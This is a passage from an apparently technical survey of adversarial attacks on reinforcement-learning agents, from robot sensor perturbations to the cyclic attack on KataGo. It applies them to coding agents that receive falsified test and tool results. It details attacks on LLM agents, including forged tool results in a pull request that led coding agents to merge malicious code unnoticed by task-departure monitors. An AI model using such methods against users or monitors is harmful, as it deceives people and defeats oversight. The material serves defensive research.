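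Suppose the agent follows the test result half the time and revises regardless of it the other half. Then *D* = 0.5 and the bound is 1. This agent earns 0.87 with accurate results and 0.53 with inverted ones, a loss of 0.34. An agent that always revises has *D* = 0 and loses nothing.

The bound is much less informative for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 20,000, although no attack could lower the total by more than 200. The bound therefore guarantees something only if *D* is below 1%. Coding tasks typically have one reward between 0 and 1 at the end, which allows a simpler argument. An attacked rollout can end differently from a clean one only if the agent chooses a different action at some step, so over *T* steps the loss is at most *T* times the largest *D*. An agent that makes 100 tool calls would also need *D* below 1% for any guarantee. In practice, the theorem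 is more useful as a reason to reduce *D* in training than as a guarantee about the result.

### Defence by penalty

The first defence adds the worst change in behaviour to the training loss:

loss = RL loss + κ Σ*ₛ* max *D*(π(· | *s*), π(· | ŝ)), with the maximum over ŝ in *B*(*s*)

The weight κ sets how much robustness matters compared with reward. In the PPO version, the robot's policy draws each action from a bell curve, so the distance reduces to the squared difference between the centres of two curves, scaled by their spread. The maximum is difficult to find, so Zhang and colleagues either searched for it with noisy gradient steps or computed an upper limit on how far the network's output could move.

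On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, ordinary PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty, the scores were 6,624 and 6,074. In Pong, an agent trained without the penalty scored a perfect 21 without an attack and the worst possible −21 under attack, while an agent trained with it scored 21 in both cases. The computed limits proved that no permitted perturbation could change any of the second agent's moves. In RoadRunner, a more complicated game, the same method could prove this for only 47.5% of moves.

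Attacking agents during training, the obvious alternative, mostly taught them to play badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half the training steps with an existing method, the one-legged robot Hopper scored 174 even without an attack during testing, compared with 3,168 after normal training. In Pong, an agent trained on attacked frames still scored −21 under a strong attack.

### Defence by a learned adversary

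The 2021 paper explains why a smoother network isn't always enough to make an agent robust. Some failures arise because tiny changes in a neural network's input can change its output erratically, but others come from the policy itself. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent on a grid whose policy was a plain table with no neural network. The adversary could make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach its goal, just by showing it a cell next to its real one.

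A coding agent that submits a broken fix after reading a false "passed" line has this second kind of weakness. It reads the line correctly and responds in a way that would be right if the line were true.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), looks for a policy that does well against its own worst attacker:

max over π of min over ν of *J*(π, ν)

*J* is the agent's expected total reward. Training alternates between using RL to improve the agent against a fixed adversary and using RL to improve the adversary against a fixed agent. Because the adversary keeps adapting, the agent can't succeed by learning the weaknesses of one particular attack.

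An agent facing a fixed adversary is in a partially observable process, where memory helps. On the grid, a policy with a memory of eight possible states almost eliminated the effect of the attack. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues therefore used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness, giving its lowest score under hundreds of attackers:

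| Robot | PPO | Penalty | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The combination was the most robust on every robot, which fits the idea that there are two separate weaknesses. The penalty alone cut HalfCheetah's clean performance by about half. On Hopper, raising κ never brought the penalty up to ATLA's level, and at the highest κ the clean score fell to 1,436.

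Memory alone did little to protect the agent. An LSTM agent trained without an adversary scored −886 on HalfCheetah under attack, slightly worse than the agent with no memory. The LSTM gave the agent access to its past observations, but the agent learned to use them for protection only when it was trained under attack.

### Robust RL in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has reduced the training experience these methods need and tested them more rigorously. ATLA roughly doubles the experience needed, because the adversary must be trained too. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) avoids this by deriving the adversary from the agent's own estimates of future reward, which the attacker aims to minimise. On HalfCheetah, the paper's best agent scored 4,647 under the worst of the attacks tested after 1 million training steps, while an ATLA agent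 scored 3,504 after 10 million. On Ant, however, the older penalty with PPO had the best worst-case score, 3,196 against 2,757 for the new method, though it used more than three times as many steps.

Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each method on each robot, whereas earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. Under these attacks, the score of an agent trained with the penalty fell from 6,129 to 401 on Walker2d. In the 2021 experiments, an agent trained with the penalty had still scored 2,908 under attack on the same robot. The two agents were different, so the extra attackers may not explain the whole gap, but a defence's score still depends heavily on how hard somebody has tried to break it.

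Their own methods set a limit on the loss and let training adjust the weight of the penalty:

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*(π) − *J*(π under the worst attack) ≤ Δ

The weight rises when the estimated loss exceeds the limit Δ and falls otherwise. One of these methods kept 4,802 of 4,983 points on HalfCheetah, and another kept 4,644 of 5,585 on Walker2d. Hopper is still hard, with a best worst-case score of 1,487. The agent that achieved it scored 2,617 without an attack, having already lost some clean performance.

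Robust RL can therefore protect simulated robots quite well against bounded changes to their sensor readings. Each robot in these tests observes between 11 and 111 numbers at a time, and the attacker can change each number only slightly.

### Text has no small perturbations

In the robot experiments, the perturbation set is a small ball around the truth:

*B*(*s*) = {ŝ : every number in ŝ is within ε of its value in *s*}

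The defence is reasonable if every altered observation stays within a ball of radius ε around the true one. The two then nearly always require similar actions, so an agent loses little by treating them alike.

A ball defined by the number of changed characters isn't useful for text. "1 failed" and "0 failed" differ by one character but require opposite actions, and two compilers can describe the same error in different words. Limiting the change in meaning instead would exclude the attacks that matter most, since a falsified return works by changing the meaning. Attackers of coding agents can write only to certain channels, but they can often write anything within them. The perturbation set is then every possible text in that channel, as in the three-state example, where any state could appear as any other.

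With such a set, the penalty trains the agent to ignore the channel. In the patch example, following honest results instead of always revising raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.94 but also raises *D* from 0 to 1. If κ is above 0.14, the penalty outweighs the gain, and training favours the agent that always revises, which is perfectly robust but does not use the test results.

Injected instructions fit the theory more easily than falsified returns do. Suppose *B*(*s*) contains a genuine log and the same log with an added instruction to put a smiley in the README. The right action is the same in both cases, so penalising a difference in behaviour does not hurt performance on the user's task. Language-model versions of the penalty use pairs like this. There is no such pair for a falsified return, because an agent that uses tests at all has to behave differently after "42 passed" than after "1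 failed".

### Goals and memory

In an SA-MDP, an attack can only mislead the agent about which state it is in. The Pong agent that missed the ball still had the goal of winning. A coding agent receives its task as text, in the same context as its observations, so an observation can also change the agent's goal.

The theory can cover injected instructions if the state includes the user's request and the perturbation set includes observations that make the agent act as if the request were different. This kind of attack is much easier to carry out. Lin and colleagues needed a prediction model, a planner and a new perturbation at every step to steer a game agent for 40 steps. An attacker who injects an instruction only has to name the goal, and the agent works out the steps.

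The usual measure of damage, the loss *V* − Ṽ, also misses this attack. If an agent fixes the leap-year bug and adds the smiley, the hidden tests pass and the reward is still 1, so the loss is zero. For the loss to reflect the attack, the reward must include a penalty for doing things the user didn't ask for. Finding the worst attack on a fixed agent would still mean solving an MDP, with a reward for achieving the attacker's aim.

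An altered observation can also affect a coding agent for longer. The Atari agents received four frames at a time, so an altered frame soon dropped out of their input. Text in a coding agent's context can stay there until the task ends and influence every later action. An attacker may therefore need to succeed only once, whereas Lin and colleagues attacked at a quarter of all steps.

Another way to exploit the agent's memory is to have a service return accurate results until the agent comes to rely on it, then return false ones. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 analysis instead assumes an adversary that always responds to the same state in the same way. The search for the worst attack is still an MDP in principle, but its state has to include the agent's whole context, which makes an exact solution infeasible.

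On the other hand, an agent with memory can compare a message with what it observed earlier. For example, it may have read the faulty function only a few steps before a test run reports that everything works. The LSTM results are a reason not to expect agents to make this comparison automatically.

### When the attacker controls the whole channel

Alternating training also needs some limit on the attacker. If an attacker in the patch example always inverts the test result, an agent trained against it will learn to submit after "failed" and revise after "passed". This earns 0.94 again, because inverted results are as informative as true ones once the agent knows the rule. But this agent earns only 0.26 when the results are unaltered, so the attacker's best response is to stop inverting them.

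If the attacker keeps adapting, the agent's only safe choice is to treat all results alike. It can then guarantee at most 0.80, by always revising. More training can't improve on this, because an attacker with full control can print the same text whether the patch works or not. Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that the problem can become trivial if the adversary has no bounds.

A very strong attacker can also prevent an agent from learning at all. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. If the bridge is the only way across and the attacker removes all useful information while the agent is on it, the agent fails every time and never receives a reward to learn from. On open ground, where many paths lead to the goal, the agent could recover from the same attack.

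Their solution adjusts the attack to the situation. Let *Q* be the best total reward that an agent can still achieve after a given action. An attack is permitted if

*Q*(under this attack) ≥ *Q*(under the worst attack) + α [*Q*(no attack) − *Q*(under the worst attack)]

Here α is the fraction of the lost reward that must remain achievable, and is unrelated to the constant in the earlier bound. At α = 1 the attack cannot reduce the reward, and at α = 0 it can use any perturbation in the set. On HalfCheetah, training at one fixed attack strength mostly made the agent robust at that strength. Training with α = 0.6 gave higher scores across the whole range of attacks and without an attack.

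This suggests training coding agents on false results only when they have another way to find out the truth, such as a test of their own whose output the attacker doesn't control.

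## Attacks by an opponent acting inside the environment

The attacks in the previous section altered the agent's input directly, which most real attackers can't do. Someone who wants to confuse a self-driving car can step into the road, but can't edit the pixels from its camera. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether an attacker could make an agent fail just by acting in the same environment. The agent's observations would then be accurate, but it would still respond badly. They use the term "adversarial policy" for an opponent that has learned to make a particular victim fail in this way.

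A compromised web service or test suite is similar to an opponent acting inside the environment. It can't directly edit a coding agent's context, but the harness adds whatever it outputs to that context.

### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues used four two-player games between simulated robots:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
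- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
- In Sumo Humans, a humanoid wins by staying on its feet after its opponent has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the robots have four legs.

Each robot observed its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained in earlier work for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against old versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and used PPO to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The new opponent received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It had no access to the victim's weights.

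When the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, as it is in an SA-MDP. Here, however, the attacker chooses a movement instead of altering the victim's observations, and the victim observes the true result.

In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker won 47% of games and the best of five trained attackers won 86%. This attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner fell over without being touched. The attackers in Kick and Defend didn't stand up either. In Sumo Humans, where falling means losing, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the attackers of the other two victims won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The method worked poorly in Sumo Ants.

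Odd behaviour alone usually wasn't enough to win. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, though they won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend. The attackers had found particular positions that the victims responded badly to.

### What happened when the victim was blind

To find out whether the attacker won through what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner. They replaced its observation of the opponent's position with a constant, typical of the start of a game, and left everything else alone. The opponent's win rates in You Shall Not Pass were:

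| Runner | Normal opponent | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Can see its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded | 78% | 1% |

Blinding the runner lowered its win rate by 31 percentage points against a normal opponent but raised it by 85 points against the attacker. The attacker was very bad at blocking, and nearly all its wins depended on the runner seeing it.

These numbers measure how much an agent gains and loses by relying on an observation channel. If a share *q* of opponents are attackers, the runner that can see wins 53 − 39*q* percent of its games and the blinded one wins 22 + 77*q* percent, so seeing is better when *q* is below about 27%. In the patch example, where an agent could obey test results or ignore them, the threshold was 21%.

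The 27% is a rough estimate. The runner had trained with sight and had no chance to adapt to losing it, so 22% probably understates how well a blind runner could do against normal opponents. On the other hand, the attacker had trained against the sighted runner, and one trained against the blind runner might have learned to trip it.

An ideal reasoner would never gain from being blinded, because it could ignore any information that didn't help. The runner couldn't do this, because its training had taught it to respond to the opponent's body but not when to ignore it.

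Gleave and colleagues also fine-tuned the runner against the attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the attacker forgot how to play normal opponents. Mixing in normal opponents mostly prevented this, though the normal opponents still won 57% of games. New attackers trained against the fine-tuned runners won at least as often as the first attacker had before the fine-tuning. But they won by lying in the way and tripping the runner, which is a more legitimate way to block. The defence may therefore have removed the easiest ways to confuse the runner.

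### The attack on KataGo

The robots were not very good at their games, so limited skill might have explained their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, capture groups by surrounding them, and compete for territory. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game could continue. Search size is measured in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human.

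Wang and colleagues played their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained it only on its own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run the network on chosen positions, but not access to its weights. The attacker began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so it trained first against an early version of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

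The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early. Both players then passed, the game ended, and the attacker won on a strict reading of the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched program.

This attacker used what is now called the cyclic attack, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

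Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The strategy transferred much better than the trained attacker did. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even when the bot started with nine extra stones, normally a decisive advantage. Others repeated the attack by hand against several programs. In August 2026, Ke Jie, a champion whom AlphaGo had beaten, described playing like a weak and confused beginner as a way to beat top programs, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is similar to the researchers' method.

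### Why KataGo blunders

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game that it lost this way. Often the estimate fell only one move before the capture, when it was too late to prevent it.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator gives the likely reason the network misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. Whether a group can survive depends on the empty points it encloses, called eyes. A rule of thumb distinguishes real eyes from false ones by looking only at the points around each eye. The rule can fail when a group loops back on itself, because the two ends of the loop protect each other. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network evaluates them using patterns that work for ordinary groups. Wu adds that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake by default.

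The parallel with execution feedback is fairly close: a false "42 passed" is rare in a coding agent's training, as rings are in KataGo's.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training, with about 0.08% of its training games starting from them at first. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again.

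Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One was nine rounds of alternating training between KataGo and an attacker, as in ATLA. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. All the attackers in this table used rings and had trained further against the defended program:

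| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates come from different attackers with different amounts of training, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they show that every defence left a weakness attackers could find. More search helped the defending network in some cases. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network was 27% instead of 65% when the network used 65,536 visits.

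Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness in that network. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, as if it could take one back, although a rule against repeating earlier positions made this illegal. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did worse than the ring attackers when KataGo searched more.

After nine rounds of training, the final program lost only a few percent of games to the eight earlier attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had made the program harder to attack. The new attack used another kind of ring. Humans find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn them almost one by one. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing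 power as learning to resist them.

The transformer result is evidence against convolutional networks being the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that trains only against itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed one in 23.9%. Both networks had learned from human games. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the other defences failed that test.

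KataGo now has transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a note from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but this concerns ordinary games rather than attacks. Wu thinks extra examples have fixed the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but that the underlying research problem is unsolved.

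### Malicious services and test suites

In the leap-year example, the compromised test runner prints the false "42 passed" and the harness delivers it unaltered, so a check for tampering in transit would find nothing wrong. Because a deployed model's weights are normally fixed, an attacker who has a copy of the agent can also train against it. KataGo was far better than any human at ordinary Go but lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat, which is a reason not to rely on general skill for protection.

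The blinding test would work on coding agents too. A researcher could replace all test output with one fixed, ordinary-looking result and measure how often the agent completes its task with and without an attacker. The RLEF experiment with unrelated feedback measured how much accurate feedback helped, but it had no attacker, so it couldn't measure how much relying on feedback might hurt performance under attack.

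The comparison with KataGo is weaker when an attacker can falsify what a coding agent observes, because KataGo sees the true board. The board shows everything KataGo needs to save its ring of stones, so better judgement could, in principle, remove its weakness entirely. Better judgement isn't enough for a coding agent that receives a falsified test result, because the result misstates the condition of the code.

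Go is also zero-sum, so KataGo's opponent is always trying to beat it, and a perfect player would lose nothing by preparing for the worst case. The output of a coding agent's tools is nearly always meant to help, and an agent that treated all of it as hostile would get little done. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* is closer to the coding agent's situation, because its attacker is a neutral third party.

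 That 2025 paper still concerns conventional RL agents, though, and not language models.

Outside zero-sum games, it is also harder to tell whether a successful attack reveals a flaw in the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) trained attackers as partners in games that need cooperation. In a coin-collecting game, the attacker refused to collect any coins, and every victim scored zero. This reveals no flaw in the victims, since no policy could have scored higher with that partner. Similarly, a service that never responds can make any coding agent fail. An attack exposes a weakness in the agent only if a more careful agent could have completed the task or at least avoided doing harm.

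Both the attacker and the system under attack also have more options in coding than in Go. A malicious service can return any text, while a Go attacker can only place a stone or pass. A coding agent can ask its user, run a different check or stop. KataGo has to keep playing by the rules, and it can check a move only by searching further with the same network that misjudges rings.

These options help only if the agent uses them. KataGo was almost certain it was winning until just before it lost the ring of stones, and a coding agent that is equally certain its change is correct after reading "42 passed" will submit it without asking anyone.

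## False results returned by tools

In 2026, several research groups altered tool output before it reached the model to measure how agents respond to false results. Most of these tests involved arithmetic, web search and customer service rather than software repositories. The agents often accepted the false results, even when they could work out the right answer themselves.

### How often agents adopt false output

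Yang and colleagues tested 14 language models with three tools:

- With web search, the models answered 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. In the plausible version, this could be a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Cruder versions used the answer to an unrelated question, or an invented name.
- With a sub-agent, a second language model that reads documents for the first, the models summarised papers and novels. The sub-agent's report on each document had one main claim replaced by a false one.
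- With a code executor, the models wrote Python to solve 300 arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues multiplied every number in the printed output by a factor that stayed the same throughout a problem. The milder errors made a number up to twice as large or as small, and the larger ones changed it by a factor of up to 101. Half of them also reversed the sign. Error messages stayed accurate.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content ends up in the final answer. The override rate is the same share, but only for items that the model usually answered correctly without the tool. These are the averages for plausible or milder errors:

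| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is better evidence of overreliance than the adoption rate, which can be high simply because an agent that looks up something it doesn't know has little else to go on. When the code executor returned false results, models gave up a third of the answers they could have got right without it. Models adopted even the larger errors 24.5% of the time.

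Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the milder errors from the code executor and Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3%, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. Reasoning before answering reduced adoption, from 37.9% to 19.2% for Qwen3-235B. Models were also less likely to adopt errors that were easy to spot. They adopted 56.3% of false outputs with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. The rate was 13.0% for addition and 57.1% for logarithms. A forged "42 passed" in the leap-year example would look exactly like a real one, so an agent would have no such clue.

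The same weakness appeared in larger models. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible false answers. Errors from two tools also added up. When six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, their accuracy fell from 98.4% with accurate tools to 19.8% when both the search tool and the code executor returned false results.

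### The same number from a tool and from a user

Six of the models also received the false results in two other ways, as information from the user or under a heading that marked them as context. This made little difference for web search, where the models adopted the false result 75.4% of the time when it came from the tool and 77.4% when it came from the user. For program output, they adopted the false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, 1.8% when it came from the user and 3.8% when it appeared under the context heading.

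Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions differed in tool access and interaction structure, as well as in where the number came from. In the tool condition, the system prompt told the model to use the tool to solve the problem. In the other two, the model had no tool and received a number along with a sum it could usually do itself. Some of the gap may therefore come from models following the instruction to use the tool, rather than from trusting a number because a tool returned it. A cleaner experiment would give the model the same tool and instruction every time and change only the source of the number.

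### Noticing the conflict and answering wrongly anyway

Models that adopted a false result had often noticed that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning in runs where a model adopted a false result. In the runs with the code executor, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, and the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. Two GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 13.8% and 4.1%, but their developer provides summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, so the figures aren't comparable. The conflict counts also include remarks about rounding and formatting.

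Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a false result included a warning about it. Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and the rate for the other models was 1.5%.

The models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, also differed between true and false results. Yang and colleagues recorded activations from three models just after the first result from the code executor. Using only runs in which the model had accepted the result, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate accurate results from false ones. On problems they had not been trained on, the probes had AUROC scores between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

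The probes may have detected something simple, such as a number too large or too small for the sum. Still, they show that the network contained information separating true results from false ones when the model accepted the false result. For arithmetic, at least, the failure lies partly in how models use that information. This may not apply to test results, where the model might have no sign that a result is false.

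### False feedback compared with none

An agent that loses accuracy when its tool returns false results might still do better with the tool than without it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running agents with the same prompt, actions and decoding settings under three conditions: the tool returned accurate evidence, false or irrelevant evidence, or no evidence. In the third condition, the agent could still call the tool but had to rely on its own knowledge.

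The calculator test used 100 mathematical word problems. When the calculator was corrupted, it shifted whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong value each time the agent repeated a sum. HotpotQA asks questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and FEVER asks whether a claim is true. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on HotpotQA, where they measure the overlap in words with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100:

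| Task and model | Accurate feedback | No feedback | False feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

In every row, models did much worse with false feedback than with none. The same pattern appeared in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner did better when it could not see its attacker. The models date from 2024 and current ones would score differently, but the design separates the loss of a useful tool from the harm done by believing false results.

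The table can also be used to estimate how often a tool can be wrong before an agent should stop using it. If the calculator is corrupted on a share *q* of problems, the agent scores 83 − 69*q* on average, which is above its score of 52 without the calculator as long as *q* is below about 45%. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the threshold is only about 21%, because GPT-4o could answer more questions without search, so it gained less from accurate results and could lose more from false ones.

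Accurate evidence later in a task offset much of the harm from earlier misleading results. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, not far below its 44.8 with accurate results throughout. An attacker who controls one reply from a service may therefore do limited harm if the agent keeps looking, but one who controls the test runner can falsify every run.

### Why a false fact is harder to catch than an order

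An agent can check an injected instruction against its user's request, but it can check a false fact only against other evidence, which also reaches it through tools. Many defences against prompt injection miss false facts because they try to stop a model from treating data as instructions, and a model that accepts a false fact is still treating it as data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) tested this with text that imitated trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author or the result of an earlier tool call. Against leading agent defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while forged data succeeded in up to 50.0%.

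They also attacked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A pull request contained malicious code, and its description contained a forged tool result that displayed harmless code. All three agents mistook the forgery for the code they had been asked to review, and merged the real pull request without reading it. They asked the user for approval first, but justified the merge by describing the forged code. The agents never abandoned the user's task, so a monitor that looks for departures from the task would not have detected the attack.

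A forged tool result is easier to stop than a false result from the tool itself, because the harness can check which calls it made. Choi and colleagues expect defences that track the origin of each piece of data to work against such forgeries if their rules are detailed enough. Tracking doesn't help when the test runner itself prints a false "42 passed", because the recorded origin is correct.

Only evidence that the attacker doesn't control can expose that kind of falsehood. Take the earlier patch example, where the patch is correct with probability 0.7, and suppose that an attacker controls the test runner with probability *q*. An honest runner reports a pass only if the patch is correct, while the attacker's always reports a pass. After one pass,

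P(correct | passed) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*q*)

If *q* is 0.1, this is 95.9%. Running the same test again adds nothing, but a pass from a second runner that has its own, independent 10% chance of being compromised raises the probability to 99.6%:

P(correct | two independent passes) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*q*²)

*SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) defines what counts as valid evidence against a false result. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concern the same thing in the same state, be unaffected by the falsification, and be enough to contradict the false claim given what the agent already knows. In the leap-year example, a test log from before the last edit would fail this standard because it describes an earlier state of the code.

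### Checking as a remedy

An agent that can check a tool's report may still fail to do so before relying on it. In one of He and colleagues' tests, an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again, but agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of these they never obtained the contrary evidence, in 27 they obtained it too late, and in 17 they had it before they first relied on the report.

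GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and adopted the falsehood in one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read the reservation again and adopted the falsehood in all 30 of its runs. When He and colleagues removed a cue to re-read the reservation, adoption rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. Checking a report against another source gives no protection if the attacker controls that source too. In another comparison, He and colleagues falsified the reservation record to match the report, and adoption rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56.

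Agents can also miss an obvious contradiction. In a different test, He and colleagues changed the date of a return flight to one that conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record. The agents used the false date in all 149 runs.

Telling an agent to check helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues compared three added instructions across six models. "Compare" told the model to weigh a result against its own knowledge, "verify" told it to make a different check if the two conflicted, and "disclose" told it to report conflicts to the user. The adoption rates were:

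| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

"Compare" also made models doubt accurate results, and lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points in search and 4.4 in summarising. "Verify" lowered accuracy very little, probably because it tells models to check only when something looks wrong. For the same reason, it would do little against a false result that looks normal. Its effect also depended on the model. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate with the code executor fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Gemma-4-31B's stayed at about 20%.

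The agent's choice of check also matters. The false code executor multiplied every number by the same factor, so repeating the original calculation would have produced the same false answer. Printing the number 1 would have revealed the factor, which the agent could then have divided out.

Zhang and colleagues tried an automatic check that queried the search tool twice and discarded the results if they differed too much. It let no false results through when 70% of results were corrupted, but Qwen2.5-7B gained only 5.9 points on HotpotQA, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.8. After the check removed the bad evidence, the agent had to answer from its own knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose by 50 percentage points on questions it could already answer without feedback and fell by about 5 on the rest. Zhang and colleagues treat this split as suggestive because it did not consistently meet the statistical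 standard they had set in advance. The check relied on corrupted results varying between queries, so an attacker who returned the same false text twice would pass it.

Coding agents have an advantage in dealing with false tool results because they can often generate new evidence, and reflection alone is a poor substitute. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tests agents in *RetryRealistic*, an environment that injects faults into their real calls to an operating system. Prompting agents to reflect did not make their recovery reliable, and the paper proposes a monitor that bases recovery on tool outputs instead. This approach is sensible for accidental failures, but under attack the monitor needs at least one output that the attacker can't falsify.

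### Labels, training and steering

Yang and colleagues also tested remedies that don't depend on the agent deciding to check, such as having the tool provider label results by reliability. Labelling search results as "low" reliability and telling the model to consider the label cut adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Without that instruction, labels had no clear effect. An attacker who controls the tool could also write the label.

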